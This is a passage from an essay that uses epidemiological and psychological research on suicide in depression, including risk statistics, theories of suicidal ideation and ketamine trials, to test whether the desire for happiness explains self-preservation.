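| Danish women after first specialist contact | 36 years | 96.2% | 3.8% |
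| Danish men after first specialist contact | 36 years | 93.3% | 6.7% |

The severity of the illness matters too, though less consistently. According to Isometsä, Finnish hospital patients with severe depression had a suicide risk only 19% higher than those with moderate depression. *Mortality in psychotic depression* reports that patients whose depression involved psychosis, such as delusions, had 2.4 times the risk of other severely depressed patients over five years. A Danish study in Isometsä's review found almost no difference between severely depressed patients with and without psychosis. If suicide closely followed unhappiness, we might expect the risk to rise more steeply and steadily with severity, although clinicians grade depression by impairment as well as by suffering.

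Risk also changes over time. Aaltonen and colleagues found that the suicide rate was highest in the first few days after patients left hospital and had fallen by more than 90% by the second year. Even in the first week, suicide followed fewer than one discharge in 1,000. Finns first admitted to hospital with depression between 2006 and 2011 had about half the risk of those first admitted in the early 1990s. Depression presumably made people at least as unhappy in 2010 as in 1992, so something besides happiness probably affects how often it ends in suicide. Treatment may have improved, or hospitals may have admitted different patients.

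### A table for 2,000 people

The Danish figures make it possible to compare people with and without depression. In the comparison group, who had never had psychiatric treatment, the risk over 36 years was 0.72% for men and 0.26% for women. If each group contains 500 men and 500 women, we would expect:

| | Did not die by suicide | Died by suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 948 | 52 | 1,000 |
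| No psychiatric treatment | 995 | 5 | 1,000 |

Depression multiplies the risk of suicide by almost 11, but the risk without depression is so small that 948 of the 1,000 people with depression do not die by suicide. A factor would have to multiply the risk without depression by about 100 to make suicide more likely than not.

Someone who predicted suicide for everybody with depression would be wrong about 948 people in 1,000. Even among the Danish patients with depression who had also harmed themselves, the risk was about 10% for men and 7% for women, so the prediction would still be wrong at least nine times out of ten. If we treat depression and suicide as yes-or-no variables, their correlation in the table is only 0.14, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one.

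The table also overstates how well depression predicts suicide, because its two groups are the same size. Suppose instead that one person in 20 has had specialist treatment for depression, and that everyone else has the comparison group's risk. Among 100,000 people, we would expect about 260 suicides among those who had been treated and 465 among the rest. Most of those who died would never have had specialist treatment for depression, though some would have had undiagnosed depression.

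The figure of 52 is probably too high for people with depression in general. *Determinants and Outcomes of Suicidal Behavior Among Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* points out that most people with depression never receive specialist treatment, so figures from specialist clinics may not apply to them.

The table is also limited as evidence for the depression objection because it covers people who have had depression at some time, most of whom will have been well for most of the 36 years. It doesn't show that 948 people in 1,000 kept themselves alive while they had no happiness and no hope of any. Nor does avoiding suicide show that someone wanted to live, since relatives, doctors or habit may have kept them alive. The Finnish figures for the first weeks after hospital are more relevant to the objection, because many of those patients were probably still unwell. Nearly all of them survived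 those weeks.

### Wanting to live and wanting to die

An unhappy person can want to live and want to die at the same time. In a study published in 1977, the psychologist Maria Kovacs and the psychiatrist Aaron Beck asked people in hospital after a suicide attempt about each wish separately, and found that many had both. Patients whose wish to die was stronger than their wish to live had been more intent on dying. Kovacs and Beck described a suicidal crisis as an internal struggle.

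The wish to live and the wish to die are separate, so people can reach the same balance between them in different ways. Suppose we score each wish 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong, then subtract the wish to die from the wish to live. A woman who strongly wants to live but also strongly wants to die to escape her suffering scores 0, and so does a man who has neither wish. She is in a crisis, while he is more like the patients with damaged basal ganglia who seemed to want nothing. Relieving her suffering might be enough to restore a clear wish to live, but he would first need to start caring about something.

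If misery creates a wish to die without removing the wish to live, a suicidal person may want to live as much as she ever did. Her crisis would show that unhappiness can work against the wish to live, but not that this wish had depended on happiness alone.

### What people say keeps them alive

In the early 1980s the psychologist Marsha Linehan and her colleagues asked 65 people why they would not end their lives. They collected 343 reasons and reduced them to the 48 questions of the Reasons for Living Inventory, published in 1983. The questions fall into six groups:

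- belief that one can survive and cope with one's problems
- responsibility to family
- concern for one's children
- fear of suicide itself
- fear of what other people would think
- moral objections

The researchers then gave the inventory to 197 shoppers in Seattle and 175 psychiatric inpatients. In both groups, people who had never been suicidal gave more weight to these reasons than people who had. Belief in their ability to cope, responsibility to family and concern for children distinguished them best.

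A hedonist can easily explain some of these reasons. People who believe they can cope often expect to feel better later, and fear is unpleasant. But people can believe they will get through something without expecting to enjoy what follows. Family duty fits the happiness claim less well. A mother who stays alive because her children need her has the same kind of reason as the dying woman with her letters, and any guilt she wants to avoid would come from caring about them.

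The reasons people give may not be the causes of what they do. Someone who is no longer suicidal may find it easier to think of reasons for living, so the reasons could be a result of her recovery. People may also mention their families because it sounds better than saying they are afraid.

Kevin Malone, Maria Oquendo and colleagues partly addressed this problem in 2000 by comparing 84 hospital patients with depression, of whom 45 had attempted suicide and 39 had not. Clinicians judged the two groups to be about equally depressed, but those who had not attempted suicide felt more responsible for their families, were more confident that they could cope, and had stronger fears and moral objections. They also felt less hopeless and less depressed, so the study doesn't separate reasons for living from hope. It does suggest that clinicians' ratings of depression are a poor measure of a patient's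 reasons for living.

### Attachment to life in old age and illness

The psychologist M. Powell Lawton studied the same question in old people, many of whom face lasting pain or disability. He introduced the term "valuation of life" for how attached a person is to her present life. This attachment can come from enjoyment, but also from hope, a sense of purpose, persistence and confidence in reaching one's goals. In a 1999 study, he and his colleagues asked about 600 people aged 70 and over how long they would want to live in various states of health. People who valued their lives more wanted to live longer, and differences in health and depression did not fully explain this.

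Lawton's results suggest that enjoyment is one of several sources of attachment to life. But his measure combines hope and enjoyment with purpose, so we can't use it to determine how much attachment would remain without hope and enjoyment. His participants were also imagining poor health, and people often adapt to an illness better than they expected.

In *Will to live in the terminally ill* (1999), the psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and his colleagues asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark the strength of their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. On average, a patient's mark moved by less than 10 millimetres from one rating to another. But the largest change within 12 hours averaged 33 millimetres, and the largest within 30 days averaged 68. Some of this must be chance, since the largest of many differences will be big even if people mark the line carelessly.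 But careless marking seems unlikely to explain changes of this size.

The will to live was weaker when patients were more depressed, anxious or short of breath, and stronger when they had a greater sense of well-being. How much each of these mattered changed as patients neared death. This is some of the best evidence that the wish to live follows feeling, because it compares patients' ratings with how they felt at the time, not with an answer they gave years earlier. It also shows that a low point may pass quickly. Doctors can often relieve breathlessness and anxiety, and a patient with little will to live in the morning may have much more by the evening.

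## Why do some people with depression become suicidal?

The cancer patients whose will to live rose and fell within a day were reacting to several things at once. Depression also has several parts, which vary between patients. One patient enjoys nothing but isn't in distress, another is in mental pain from the moment he wakes up, and a third still laughs at films but is sure her life will never get better.

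The happiness claim could explain suicidal ideation whether the cause is pain, lost hope or a lack of pleasure, but in different ways. If a lack of pleasure causes it, the wish to live depends on enjoyment. If pain causes it, people can lose much of their enjoyment and still want to live, as long as they aren't suffering too badly. If lost hope causes it, the wish to live depends on what people expect, as inferential hedonists say.

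### Missing pleasure

*Anhedonia is associated with suicidal ideation independently of depression* combines 15 studies, which compared 657 people who had thought about suicide in the past week with 6,690 who had not. Those with suicidal thoughts scored on average 0.57 standard deviations higher on scales of anhedonia. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with recent suicidal thoughts would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them about 66% of the time.

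The link remained after the researchers adjusted for depression and other psychiatric disorders. But depression questionnaires usually include questions about loss of interest and suicidal thoughts, so adjusting for the total score removes some of what the researchers wanted to measure. The anhedonia scales also couldn't distinguish people who had stopped wanting things from people who had stopped enjoying them.

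A newer analysis of 20 studies and 11,212 people found a correlation of 0.32 between anhedonia and suicidality among psychiatric patients, so anhedonia accounts for about a tenth of the variation in suicidality. The correlation was higher, at 0.40, for lost pleasure in other people's company, though someone who no longer enjoys company may also be lonely. *The association of different dimensions of anhedonia* found that, among about 240 adolescents with mood disorders, those who looked forward to things less had more suicidal ideation, as did those who enjoyed things less.

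The evidence about suicidal acts is less consistent. *Can Anhedonia Be Considered a Suicide Risk Factor?* reports that all seven studies of patients with mood disorders linked anhedonia to suicidal behaviour, but studies of some other groups found no link or the opposite one. A study of 395 psychiatric outpatients, *anhedonia and suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2018), found worse suicidal ideation in people who had recently lost pleasure, but not in those who had never felt much. Neither group was more likely to have attempted suicide. Perhaps people who have always enjoyed little have built their lives around other things, or perhaps a recent loss of pleasure is a sign of a new episode of depression, which brings pain and hopelessness.

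### Mental pain

Psychological pain is mental suffering that feels unbearable. *Psychological Pain in Suicidality* (Ducasse, Holden and colleagues, 2018) combined 20 studies of it. The table compares its results with the figure for anhedonia. The last column, calculated from the differences, gives the chance that a randomly chosen person from the suicidal group scores higher than one from the comparison group.

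| What the studies compared | Difference in standard deviations | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Anhedonia, in people with and without suicidal thoughts in the past week | 0.57 | 66% |
| Pain, in people with and without suicidal thoughts in the past week | 1.15 | 79% |
| Pain, in people who have and haven't ever attempted suicide | 0.72 | 69% |
| The same, where the two groups had similar depression scores | 0.32 | 59% |
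| The same, where their depression scores differed | 1.46 | 85% |

Pain is linked about twice as strongly to recent suicidal thoughts as anhedonia is. But the two figures come from different studies, and part of the gap may come from the questions used to measure pain, because asking someone whether she can bear her pain any longer is close to asking whether she wants to escape it.

Much of the link between pain and past suicide attempts disappears when the people who have attempted suicide and those who haven't are about equally depressed. But those studies measured pain on the day of the interview, and the attempts may have happened years before. When Ducasse and colleagues looked at attempts in the past week, the difference in pain was between 0.81 and 1.00 standard deviations, whether or not the groups differed in depression. The attempt may have caused some of that pain.

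Studies that follow people over time are more useful. *Psychological pain and suicidal behavior* describes a two-year study of students at high risk. Psychological pain, depression and hopelessness were closely related, but only pain still predicted suicidal thoughts when the researchers considered all three together. In a four-month study of 611 students, changes in pain and hopelessness both predicted changes in suicidal thoughts. *Mental Pain and Suicide* cites a three-year study in which suicidal motivation changed along with pain, but not with depression or hopelessness. Because the three are so closely related, small differences in how well each questionnaire works could determine which one appears to be the best predictor.

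### What hopelessness predicts

By the end of 2014, researchers had published 166 studies that used depression or hopelessness to predict later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Taken together, they gave these odds ratios, where 2 means that the odds doubled and 1 means no effect:

| Measured at the start | Later suicidal thoughts | Later attempt | Later death by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 2.19 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
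| A diagnosis of depression | 2.48 | 2.38 | 1.50 |
| More depressive symptoms | 1.57 | 1.30 | no clear link |

Some well-known earlier studies reported that these things multiplied the risk by 20 or 30. Suicide is so rare that doubling the American rate would raise it only from about 13 to 26 in 100,000 a year. The true effects are probably smaller still, because studies that found no link were less likely to be published.

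The Danish finding that depression multiplied the risk of suicide by almost 11 may not conflict with this, because the studies used different comparison groups. The Danish study compared patients with people who had never had psychiatric treatment, while many of the 166 studies compared patients with other patients, who had problems of their own. The 166 studies also followed people for nine years on average and usually measured their feelings only once, so hopelessness could be a poor long-term predictor and still matter a great deal on the day someone attempts suicide.

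Hopelessness also seems more closely related to thinking about suicide than to attempting it. Qiu, Klonsky and Klein followed 142 depressed patients for ten years and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Hopelessness predicts suicide ideation but not attempts*. *Clinical predictors of suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and suicide death*, which covers studies of people with depression, found that hopelessness predicted both suicidal thoughts and attempts, but thoughts more reliably. *Predicting six month follow‐up of suicidal thoughts and attempts among youth* found that, among 652 anxious young people who had come to an emergency department, hopelessness was related to suicidal thoughts six months later but not to attempts, while more severe depression was related to both.

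### Four theories

The American psychologist Edwin Shneidman thought that unbearable mental pain, which he called "psychache", causes suicide. On his theory, failure, shame and loneliness make people suicidal only if they cause such pain. This would explain why a patient who doesn't enjoy anything but isn't suffering may have no suicidal thoughts, but not why most people in severe mental pain never attempt suicide.

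The psychologist Roy Baumeister, in *Suicide as escape from self* (1990), started further back, with disappointment. His theory runs roughly as follows:

1. Something falls far short of what a person expected of herself or her life.
2. She blames herself, so thinking about herself becomes painful.
3. She tries to escape the pain by narrowing her attention to the present and to small, concrete tasks, and by refusing to think about what anything means.
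4. In this state her thinking becomes rigid and her inhibitions weaken, so she may consider things she would normally reject.

If Baumeister is right, some people in a suicidal crisis can't think past the next hour, so they aren't weighing the happiness they can expect from the rest of their lives, as the deliberative version of the happiness claim says they do. Six later studies offer some support. In these studies, ideas related to suicide came to mind more easily when people realised that they had failed to meet an important standard, though this doesn't show that they wanted to act on those ideas.

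Thomas Joiner, another American psychologist, proposed that people want to die when they feel that they don't belong and are a burden on others, and have no hope that this will change. Depression can make a person certain that she is a burden even when her family would strongly disagree. Joiner added that wanting to die isn't enough to make someone attempt suicide, because people also fear pain and death. *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010) explains that this fear can weaken after repeated painful or frightening experiences. On Joiner's theory, the fear of death keeps protecting people after they stop wanting to live, much as Hume's horror of death would.

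Klonsky and May (2015), in *The Three-Step Theory (3ST)*, kept Joiner's distinction between thoughts and acts but changed the causes:

1. A person whose daily life is painful, and who has no hope that it will improve, begins to think about suicide.
2. These thoughts become strong only if her pain is greater than her connectedness, meaning her attachment to people, work, projects or anything else that keeps her invested in living.
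3. Strong suicidal thoughts lead to an attempt only if she has the capacity to make one, which depends on her temperament, her experiences and her circumstances.

Their argument for the first step resembles reinforcement hedonism. They say that if living hurts every day, life becomes a punishment, and punishment weakens the desire for whatever causes it. But that doesn't explain why hope matters. A rat that gets a shock whenever it presses a lever will soon stop pressing it, regardless of what it expects in the future. Hope matters if people choose based on what they expect to happen to them, which is closer to inferential hedonism. The second step depends little on either view, because a person's attachment to her children or her work may not be a desire for pleasure.

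Klonsky and May give the example of a graduate who has moved back in with her parents and sees no future for herself, but is comfortable and has friends to see. They think she is unlikely to consider suicide, because hopelessness without pain isn't enough. A person with no hope, no pain and no pleasure would be a better test, since the graduate still enjoys her days. The professor with damaged basal ganglia came close to being such a person, and he kept eating.

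### Do pain and hopelessness have to combine?

Klonsky and May gave online questionnaires to 910 American adults, about a fifth of whom currently had suicidal thoughts. Pain, hopelessness and the interaction between them accounted for 41% of the variation in suicidal ideation, compared with 30% for Joiner's two causes. *Examining the Three-Step Theory (3ST) of Suicide in a Prospective Study* (Tsai, Lari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 190 psychiatric inpatients in Canada and found figures of 68% and 62%. In both groups, hopelessness was slightly more closely linked to suicidal thoughts than pain was.

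These percentages come from answers people gave at one sitting, so they don't show which came first. But patients in more pain when the study began had a stronger desire for suicide three months after leaving hospital, with a correlation of 0.51. The correlation for hopelessness was 0.44.

The theory differs from Shneidman's in its claim that pain and hopelessness have to occur together. The support for this is mixed. The interaction between the two added only 3 percentage points to the variation explained among the adults and 4 among the patients, and *Psychache, Hopelessness, and Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors* also found a small effect in 11,399 Chinese students. The people with severe ideation are better evidence. All 34 of them, 12 adults and 22 patients, were in the upper half of their group for both pain and hopelessness.

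But most people who were high on both pain and hopelessness did not have severe suicidal thoughts. This was true of 271 of the 283 adults and 55 of the 77 patients. Even if both are necessary for such thoughts, they are far from sufficient.

Joiner's theory has a similar weakness. Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017) reviewed a decade of studies from several countries in a paper also called *The interpersonal theory of suicide*. The causes combined as Joiner expected, but the effects were modest, and other ways of combining them predicted suicide risk about as well. The evidence therefore supports his list of causes better than his account of how they combine.

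The studies gave fairly good support to the second step, connectedness. Among adults with high pain and high hopelessness, those who felt more connected had less suicidal ideation, with a correlation of −0.36, compared with −0.14 among everyone else. Among the patients, the corresponding correlations were −0.53 and −0.43. Like the reasons for living that people give in surveys, this suggests that attachments can protect people who are suffering. But both studies measured only whether people felt they belonged with others. Company is one of life's main pleasures, so a hedonist can explain this result too. She would have more trouble explaining it if a dull but important job protected people just as well.

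### From thoughts to action

An international survey that Klonsky and May cite found that between two-thirds and three-quarters of people who had seriously considered suicide had never attempted it. The proportion may be higher among university students. In one set of pooled studies, 22.3% of students had thought about suicide at some time and 3.2% had attempted it, so about six in seven of those who had thought about it had never made an attempt. Most people who attempt suicide survive.

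If fear of death holds people back from suicide, those who have attempted it should be less afraid than those who have only thought about it. Klonsky and May compared 127 people who had attempted suicide with 246 who had only considered it. Those who had attempted suicide scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on a scale of capacity for suicide, which covers low fear of pain and death as well as practical circumstances. A randomly chosen person from this group would score higher than one from the other group about 62% of the time. This difference is small for a theory that uses capacity to explain why some people act and others don't. It could also be a result of the attempt, since people may be less afraid of something they have been through.

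Tsai and colleagues avoided the second problem by measuring fear first. Of the 102 patients they followed for the whole study, 15 attempted suicide. Patients who had always had little fear of pain and death were no more likely to make an attempt than the others, nor were those whose fear had declined. Only practical circumstances predicted attempts. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and at least ten of the patients who dropped out had also made an attempt. Tsai and colleagues point out that most of their patients had attempted suicide before the study, so few may have had much fear left to lose.

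That is possible, but it leaves Joiner's most interesting idea with little support from the patients it should fit best. The result about circumstances is more useful in practice. Suicidal crises are often short, so making a person's surroundings safer can protect her until the crisis passes, even if nobody has yet found a way to ease her pain.

### A bias towards escape

The psychologist Alexander Millner and his colleagues looked for a cause unrelated to what people think of their lives. *Computational Modeling of Uncertainty and Volatility Beliefs in Escape-Avoidance Learning* describes their task, in which people learn when to press a key and when to hold back. In some rounds an unpleasant noise is already playing, and they have to learn whether pressing the key or holding back will stop it. In others the noise hasn't started, and they have to learn how to prevent it.

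People tend to do something when they want to escape, even if keeping still would work better. Millner's group found that this bias was stronger in people with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A simplified model shows how such a bias works:

P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_press − V_still + b)))

The symbols are:

- *P(press)*, the chance that the player presses the key
- *V_press* and *V_still*, the values she has learned to place on pressing and on keeping still
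- *b*, her bias towards action, which doesn't depend on what she has learned

Suppose a player has learned that keeping still is better than pressing the key by 2 units. With no bias, she will press it by mistake about 12% of the time. With a bias of 1 toward pressing, that rises to 27%, although she has learned the same thing.

A bias like this usually protects people. Someone who smells smoke in the night, for example, is safer acting at once. But a person can't walk away from mental pain, and often the best thing she can do is wait for it to ease, with someone beside her. A strong urge to act could then put her in danger, even though the same urge normally helps keep her alive. This explanation resembles Soper's idea that pain drives animals to escape, but it doesn't require her to have decided whether life is worth living.

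Pressing a key to stop a noise is very different from a suicidal crisis, and the bias might result from past crises rather than cause them. *Suicide prevention and ketamine* reports that people who have attempted suicide were also worse at comparing values and responded less to rewards in a game with three options, so poor choices under pressure may have more than one cause.

Hopelessness could strengthen the bias. In *A Computational Model of Hopelessness and Active-Escape Bias in Suicidality*, simulated players fell back on built-in reactions when they expected that nothing they learned would help, and they showed the same bias that Millner's group had found. They became hopeless in several ways, such as learning too much from bad outcomes or believing that they had no control over what was upsetting them. A simulation can't show that this happens in people, but if it does, hopelessness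 may make a person more likely to act on impulse as well as making the future look bleak.

### Which feelings does ketamine change?

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that doctors also give to some people whose depression has not improved with other treatments. It can work within hours, so researchers can see which symptoms improve together. In a 2018 trial led by Michael Grunebaum, 80 depressed patients with suicidal thoughts received either ketamine or a sedative. A day later, suicidal thoughts had fallen by at least half in 55% of the ketamine group and 30% of the sedative group. Improvement in depression accounted for only about a third of ketamine's greater effect on suicidal thoughts, which suggests that these thoughts can ease partly for reasons other than better mood.

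Two larger trials of esketamine, a closely related drug, found almost the reverse. Depression improved more with esketamine than with a placebo, but suicidal thoughts fell by about the same amount in both groups. All the patients also received hospital care and antidepressants, which alone may have caused most of the drop in suicidal thoughts.

Anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, may be part of the explanation. An analysis of several ketamine trials in people with treatment-resistant major depression or bipolar disorder suggested that suicidal thoughts fell along with anhedonia, even after the researchers allowed for other depressive symptoms. This is some of the better evidence that a lack of pleasure contributes to suicidal thoughts. But ketamine might also relieve mental pain, and people in less pain would probably find it easier to enjoy things. Patients can also often tell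 that they have had ketamine, which may give them hope. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to measure pain, pleasure and hope every few hours to show which changed first.

### When energy returns before mood

Many clinicians believe that the risk of suicide rises early in recovery because energy comes back before mood does, so a patient who was too exhausted to act on her suicidal thoughts becomes able to act while she still has them. This is plausible because, in the effort experiments, people with depression were less ready to act at all, and this could hold back harmful actions as well as helpful ones. The suicide rate is also highest in the first days after patients leave hospital, when many have only begun to improve.

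But people who leave hospital lose the company of staff and go home to whatever was troubling them, so their risk could rise even if their energy stayed the same. In 2006 Gregory Simon and his colleagues examined the health records of American outpatients and found that suicide attempts were most common in the month before people started an antidepressant and became less common afterwards. If treatment usually restored energy first and this were dangerous, we would expect attempts to increase after it began. This isn't decisive, because a crisis is often what brings people to a doctor, and a few patients may get worse even if attempts fall on average. In trials, some people under 25 had more suicidal thoughts soon after starting an antidepressant, which is why doctors watch them closely in the first weeks. Agitation might explain this just as well as returning energy.

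A direct test would record patients' energy, mood and suicidal thoughts every day during treatment, to see whether the danger is greatest when energy has risen but pain has not yet eased. Without such a test, it is sensible to keep visiting a friend who has started to get up and dress again, and to ask how she is feeling. Most people at this stage go on to recover.

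## Does suicide in depression refute the happiness claim?

The objection from depression relies on people who still want to be happy but stop protecting their lives. Defenders of the happiness claim can reply that such a person is still avoiding pain, that she is ill, that she has misjudged her future, or that depression has damaged her mood and her self-protection separately. Each answer works for some versions of the claim but not others.

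### Escape from pain

Hedonists have always counted avoiding pain as a motive alongside seeking pleasure. They can therefore say that a suicidal person has the same motive as everyone else. She is suffering, wants it to stop, and wrongly believes that only death will stop it. The same desire that once led her to eat well and see her doctor now makes her want to die. Psychological pain is about twice as strongly associated with recent suicidal thoughts as anhedonia is, which fits this account. Schopenhauer's view of suicide as a protest against the conditions of a person's life fits it too.

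This is a good answer to anyone who thinks suicide must have some motive besides pleasure and pain, but it is much less useful for explaining self-preservation. Thirst normally keeps people alive by making them drink, but it can also make a shipwrecked sailor drink seawater, which dehydrates him further. Whether thirst saves or harms people depends on what they have to drink. Similarly, avoiding pain protects people when the pain comes from a hot pan or an empty stomach, but it can endanger them when the pain comes from depression and they can't see how to relieve it. Hedonists who give this answer can still say that pleasure and pain lie behind every motive, but they can no longer say that the desire for happiness dependably keeps people alive, which is the claim the objection was meant to refute.

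Some suicidal people also don't seem to be seeking relief. Janse van Vuuren (2025), in *The Type of Feelings of Worthlessness That Poses a High Risk*, notes that clinical researchers largely agree that feeling worthless is one of the strongest risk factors for suicide in depression. A woman who feels worthless may think mainly about the trouble she believes she causes her family. Feeling worthless does hurt, as a hedonist will point out, but if she only wanted to escape the hurt, easing it should be enough to end her wish to die, even if she still thought herself a burden. If she is acting on the belief that she is a burden, she needs to learn that it is false, and her family can often tell her so.

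Relief, like the rest Augustine wrote about, is something only a living person can feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suicidal people can find it hard to grasp that death is final and may imagine they will go on having experiences. Many are also ambivalent and hope that someone will step in. That hope makes much more sense if they want the pain to stop and would like to live than if they want only to die.

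### Can a claim that fits both outcomes be tested?

Pascal's version of the happiness claim fits both living and dying, but a theory can fit opposite outcomes and still be testable. Gravity explains both why a stone sinks in a pond and why a cork rises, because gravity pulls the water down and the water pushes the lighter cork up. We can test this explanation by weighing and measuring both objects before we drop them in. Similarly, to test inferential hedonism, we would have to find out what a person expects from life before we see what she does. If we infer her expectations from her choice, they will always fit the theory.

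The case that Garson couldn't find would refute inferential hedonism. For survival, it would be someone who wants to live while expecting neither pleasure nor relief from it. Reinforcement hedonism is harder to refute, because the pleasure of imagining a future could keep her wish to live going. The two views therefore differ on what they can allow:

| What researchers might find | Inferential hedonism | Reinforcement hedonism |
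|---|---|---|
| A person expects no pleasure or relief but still wants to live a few weeks later | Counts against it | Fits it, because old desires take time to fade |
| She still wants to live years later, and enjoys imagining a future | Counts against it | Fits it |
| She still wants to live years later, and doesn't enjoy imagining a future | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| She stops wanting to live as soon as she stops expecting pleasure or relief | Fits it | Hard to explain if she had long enjoyed life |

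Hedonists usually deal with awkward cases by redescribing them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, they say that a father who wants his child to have a good start in life is really enjoying his own good intention, and that a soldier who dies for his comrades expects half a second of pleasure at his own heroism. As with the dying woman who supposedly still expects some pleasure, the fact that hedonists can tell such a story is no evidence that it is true. For example, a finding that soldiers who expect no such pleasure are less willing to risk their lives would be evidence for the story about the soldier.

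Hedonists could also make the claim true by defining "being motivated" as aiming at pleasure. The encyclopedia compares this to Humpty Dumpty making words mean whatever he chose. People who disagree could still ask the same question in other words. Garson admits that his own view would be similarly trivial if "pleasure" meant whatever strengthens desires. He thinks it avoids this problem because something other than pleasure could strengthen a desire, as may happen when drugs act on the dopamine system.

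### A failing heart

A hedonist can reply that suicide in depression doesn't refute the happiness claim, just as a failing heart doesn't show that hearts don't pump. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan worked out the idea behind this comparison in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, the function of an organ is whatever earlier organs of its kind did that explains why animals still have them. Earlier hearts helped animals leave descendants by pumping blood, so pumping is the function of every heart, including one that has stopped.

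On Millikan's account, an organ or cell can have a function that it rarely performs. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one, because enough of them did so in the past. Performing a function also depends on normal conditions, so a healthy heart can't keep a diver alive without air. Millikan defines normal conditions as those that helped earlier examples to succeed, whether or not they are common now.

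If pleasure and pain evolved because they helped animals protect themselves, protecting life is still their function even when depression keeps them from doing it. The evolutionary version of the happiness claim therefore doesn't imply that self-preservation reliably follows happiness in everyone, so cases of suicide don't refute it.

Inferential hedonists can't use the same defence so easily, because they make a claim about what every person wants. They could limit the claim to healthy people, but then they could no longer cite depressed people who lose hope and stop wanting to live as evidence for it. A desire's function also differs from a person's motive. Garson points out that, on Millikan's view, a desire that lasts because of its link with pleasure has the function of producing pleasure. So if reinforcement hedonism is true, a depressed woman's wish to live is failing in its function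 even while it keeps her alive, and she would be right not to care about that failure.

The comparison with the heart can also be used against the hedonist. Blood stops flowing when the heart stops, which is how we know that the body has no other pump. If it kept flowing in most patients, doctors would look for one. Most people who lose their happiness to depression go on protecting their lives, which is likewise a reason to look for another motive for staying alive.

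It is also unclear whether depression is a breakdown. Nesse thinks that ordinary low mood is useful but severe depression isn't. According to an article in Psychiatric Times, people who see major depression as an adaptation should provide credible evidence that it improves thinking, problem-solving or social skills. Without such evidence, it is hard to believe that severe depression is useful. But it may still not be a breakdown, just as a smoke alarm that goes off in a steamy bathroom isn't broken. A working mood system might produce severe depression in a woman trapped for years in a violent marriage. Her doctor would then need to help her change her circumstances as well as treat her symptoms.

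Which of these is right makes little difference to the evolutionary version. If the mood system has broken down, or is working in conditions it did not evolve for, we can learn little about its function from its failures. Severe depression would be stronger evidence against this version if it were the normal response to ordinary setbacks and regularly made people stop protecting themselves, though even then pleasure and pain could have protected our ancestors on average.

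A hedonist who says that depression is a breakdown in a person's motives needs evidence other than the suicidal behaviour itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that some psychiatrists partly define mental illness by such behaviour. If the hedonist concludes that a person's motives have broken down because she has stopped protecting her life, no case could count against his claim. He can avoid this circular reasoning by relying on other signs of depression, such as disturbed sleep and slowed movement. But he would then have to count depressed people who show these signs and still protect their lives as ill too.

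### Misjudging the future

An inferential hedonist can say that a suicidal person wants to be happy as much as anyone, but that depression has made her misjudge her future. Similarly, a man who misses his train because he misread the timetable still wanted to catch it.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt, in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975), explained how depression could distort a person's decision about whether to go on living. He thought that a person making this decision compares several possible futures, or "world-courses". The best future for her is the one she would choose if she made the best use of her information and took all her desires into account. Depression makes her worse at this comparison because it can "primitivize one's intellectual processes", as Brandt is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She misjudges how likely things are, and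 her present suffering leads her to give too little weight to good things that may come later.

Either error can make a good future look bad. Suppose a woman will be depressed for another six months and then fairly well for four and a half years. On a scale from −10 to 10, her mood will be −6 during the depression and 3 afterward, which averages 2.1 over the five years. If she thinks the depression will never end, she will expect an average of −6. If she knows it will end but gives the later months only a tenth of their proper weight, she will expect a weighted average of about −1.7. These numbers only illustrate the two errors, and nobody can really score her own future this way, least of all while depressed.

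Hopelessness is associated with suicidal thoughts, and suicides in Italian prisons fell after news that gave inmates hope. Inferential hedonism explains both facts well. It can also explain why people so often want to live again after a depressive episode ends, since by then they can see that their forecast of unhappiness was wrong.

Some depressed people insist that their forecast is right. In *Ethics for the Depressed*, Fitzpatrick (2022) imagines someone who says that the world is hopeless and that her own hopelessness is a rational response to it. Fitzpatrick finds this argument powerful, because pessimism about the world may sometimes predict the future better than optimism, but thinks it lacks a necessary premise. Even if wars and injustice continue, it doesn't follow that she will never again enjoy a friend's company or care about her work, since people who share her view of the world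 often do both.

Brandt's account doesn't favour hedonism over its rivals, though. He asks what a person would choose if she considered all her desires, and these need not be desires for happiness. A depressed man might want, for its own sake, to see his daughter qualify as a nurse, but forget how much he wants this or wrongly assume that she never will. Someone who rejects hedonism can explain his loss of hope just as well as a hedonist can.

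Some people in a crisis also make no forecast at all. Dombrovski and Hallquist suggest that suicide can result when a crisis overwhelms a person's ability to search for options, to learn and imagine possible futures, or to choose well. A woman may never think of ringing her brother, for example, and so never consider what would happen if she did. Company helps partly because someone else can think of the options she has missed. A suicidal impulse also often passes by itself, so a person who feels one has good reason to put off any decision and tell somebody.

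Like the appeal to pain, the appeal to bad forecasts makes the desire for happiness a less dependable protection against suicide. If the desire keeps people alive only while they expect to be happy, and depression regularly destroys that expectation, then the desire fails when they need it most. The appeal does preserve the hedonist's explanation of why the desire fails.

### One cause, two effects

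Depression might lower a person's mood and weaken her self-protection by separate routes. Influenza, similarly, causes both fever and muscle aches, but the fever may not cause the aches. If depression works this way, then mood and self-protection often declining together wouldn't show that one depends on the other.

Suppose we study 100 people with depression and 100 without. In the first group 20 people are happy, and in the second 80 are. Of those with depression, 60% look after themselves well, whether or not they are happy. Of the others, 90% do, again whether or not they are happy. Happiness makes no difference in this example, but the combined figures suggest that it does:

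| | Look after themselves well | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 72 + 12 = 84 | 100 |
| Unhappy | 18 + 48 = 66 | 100 |

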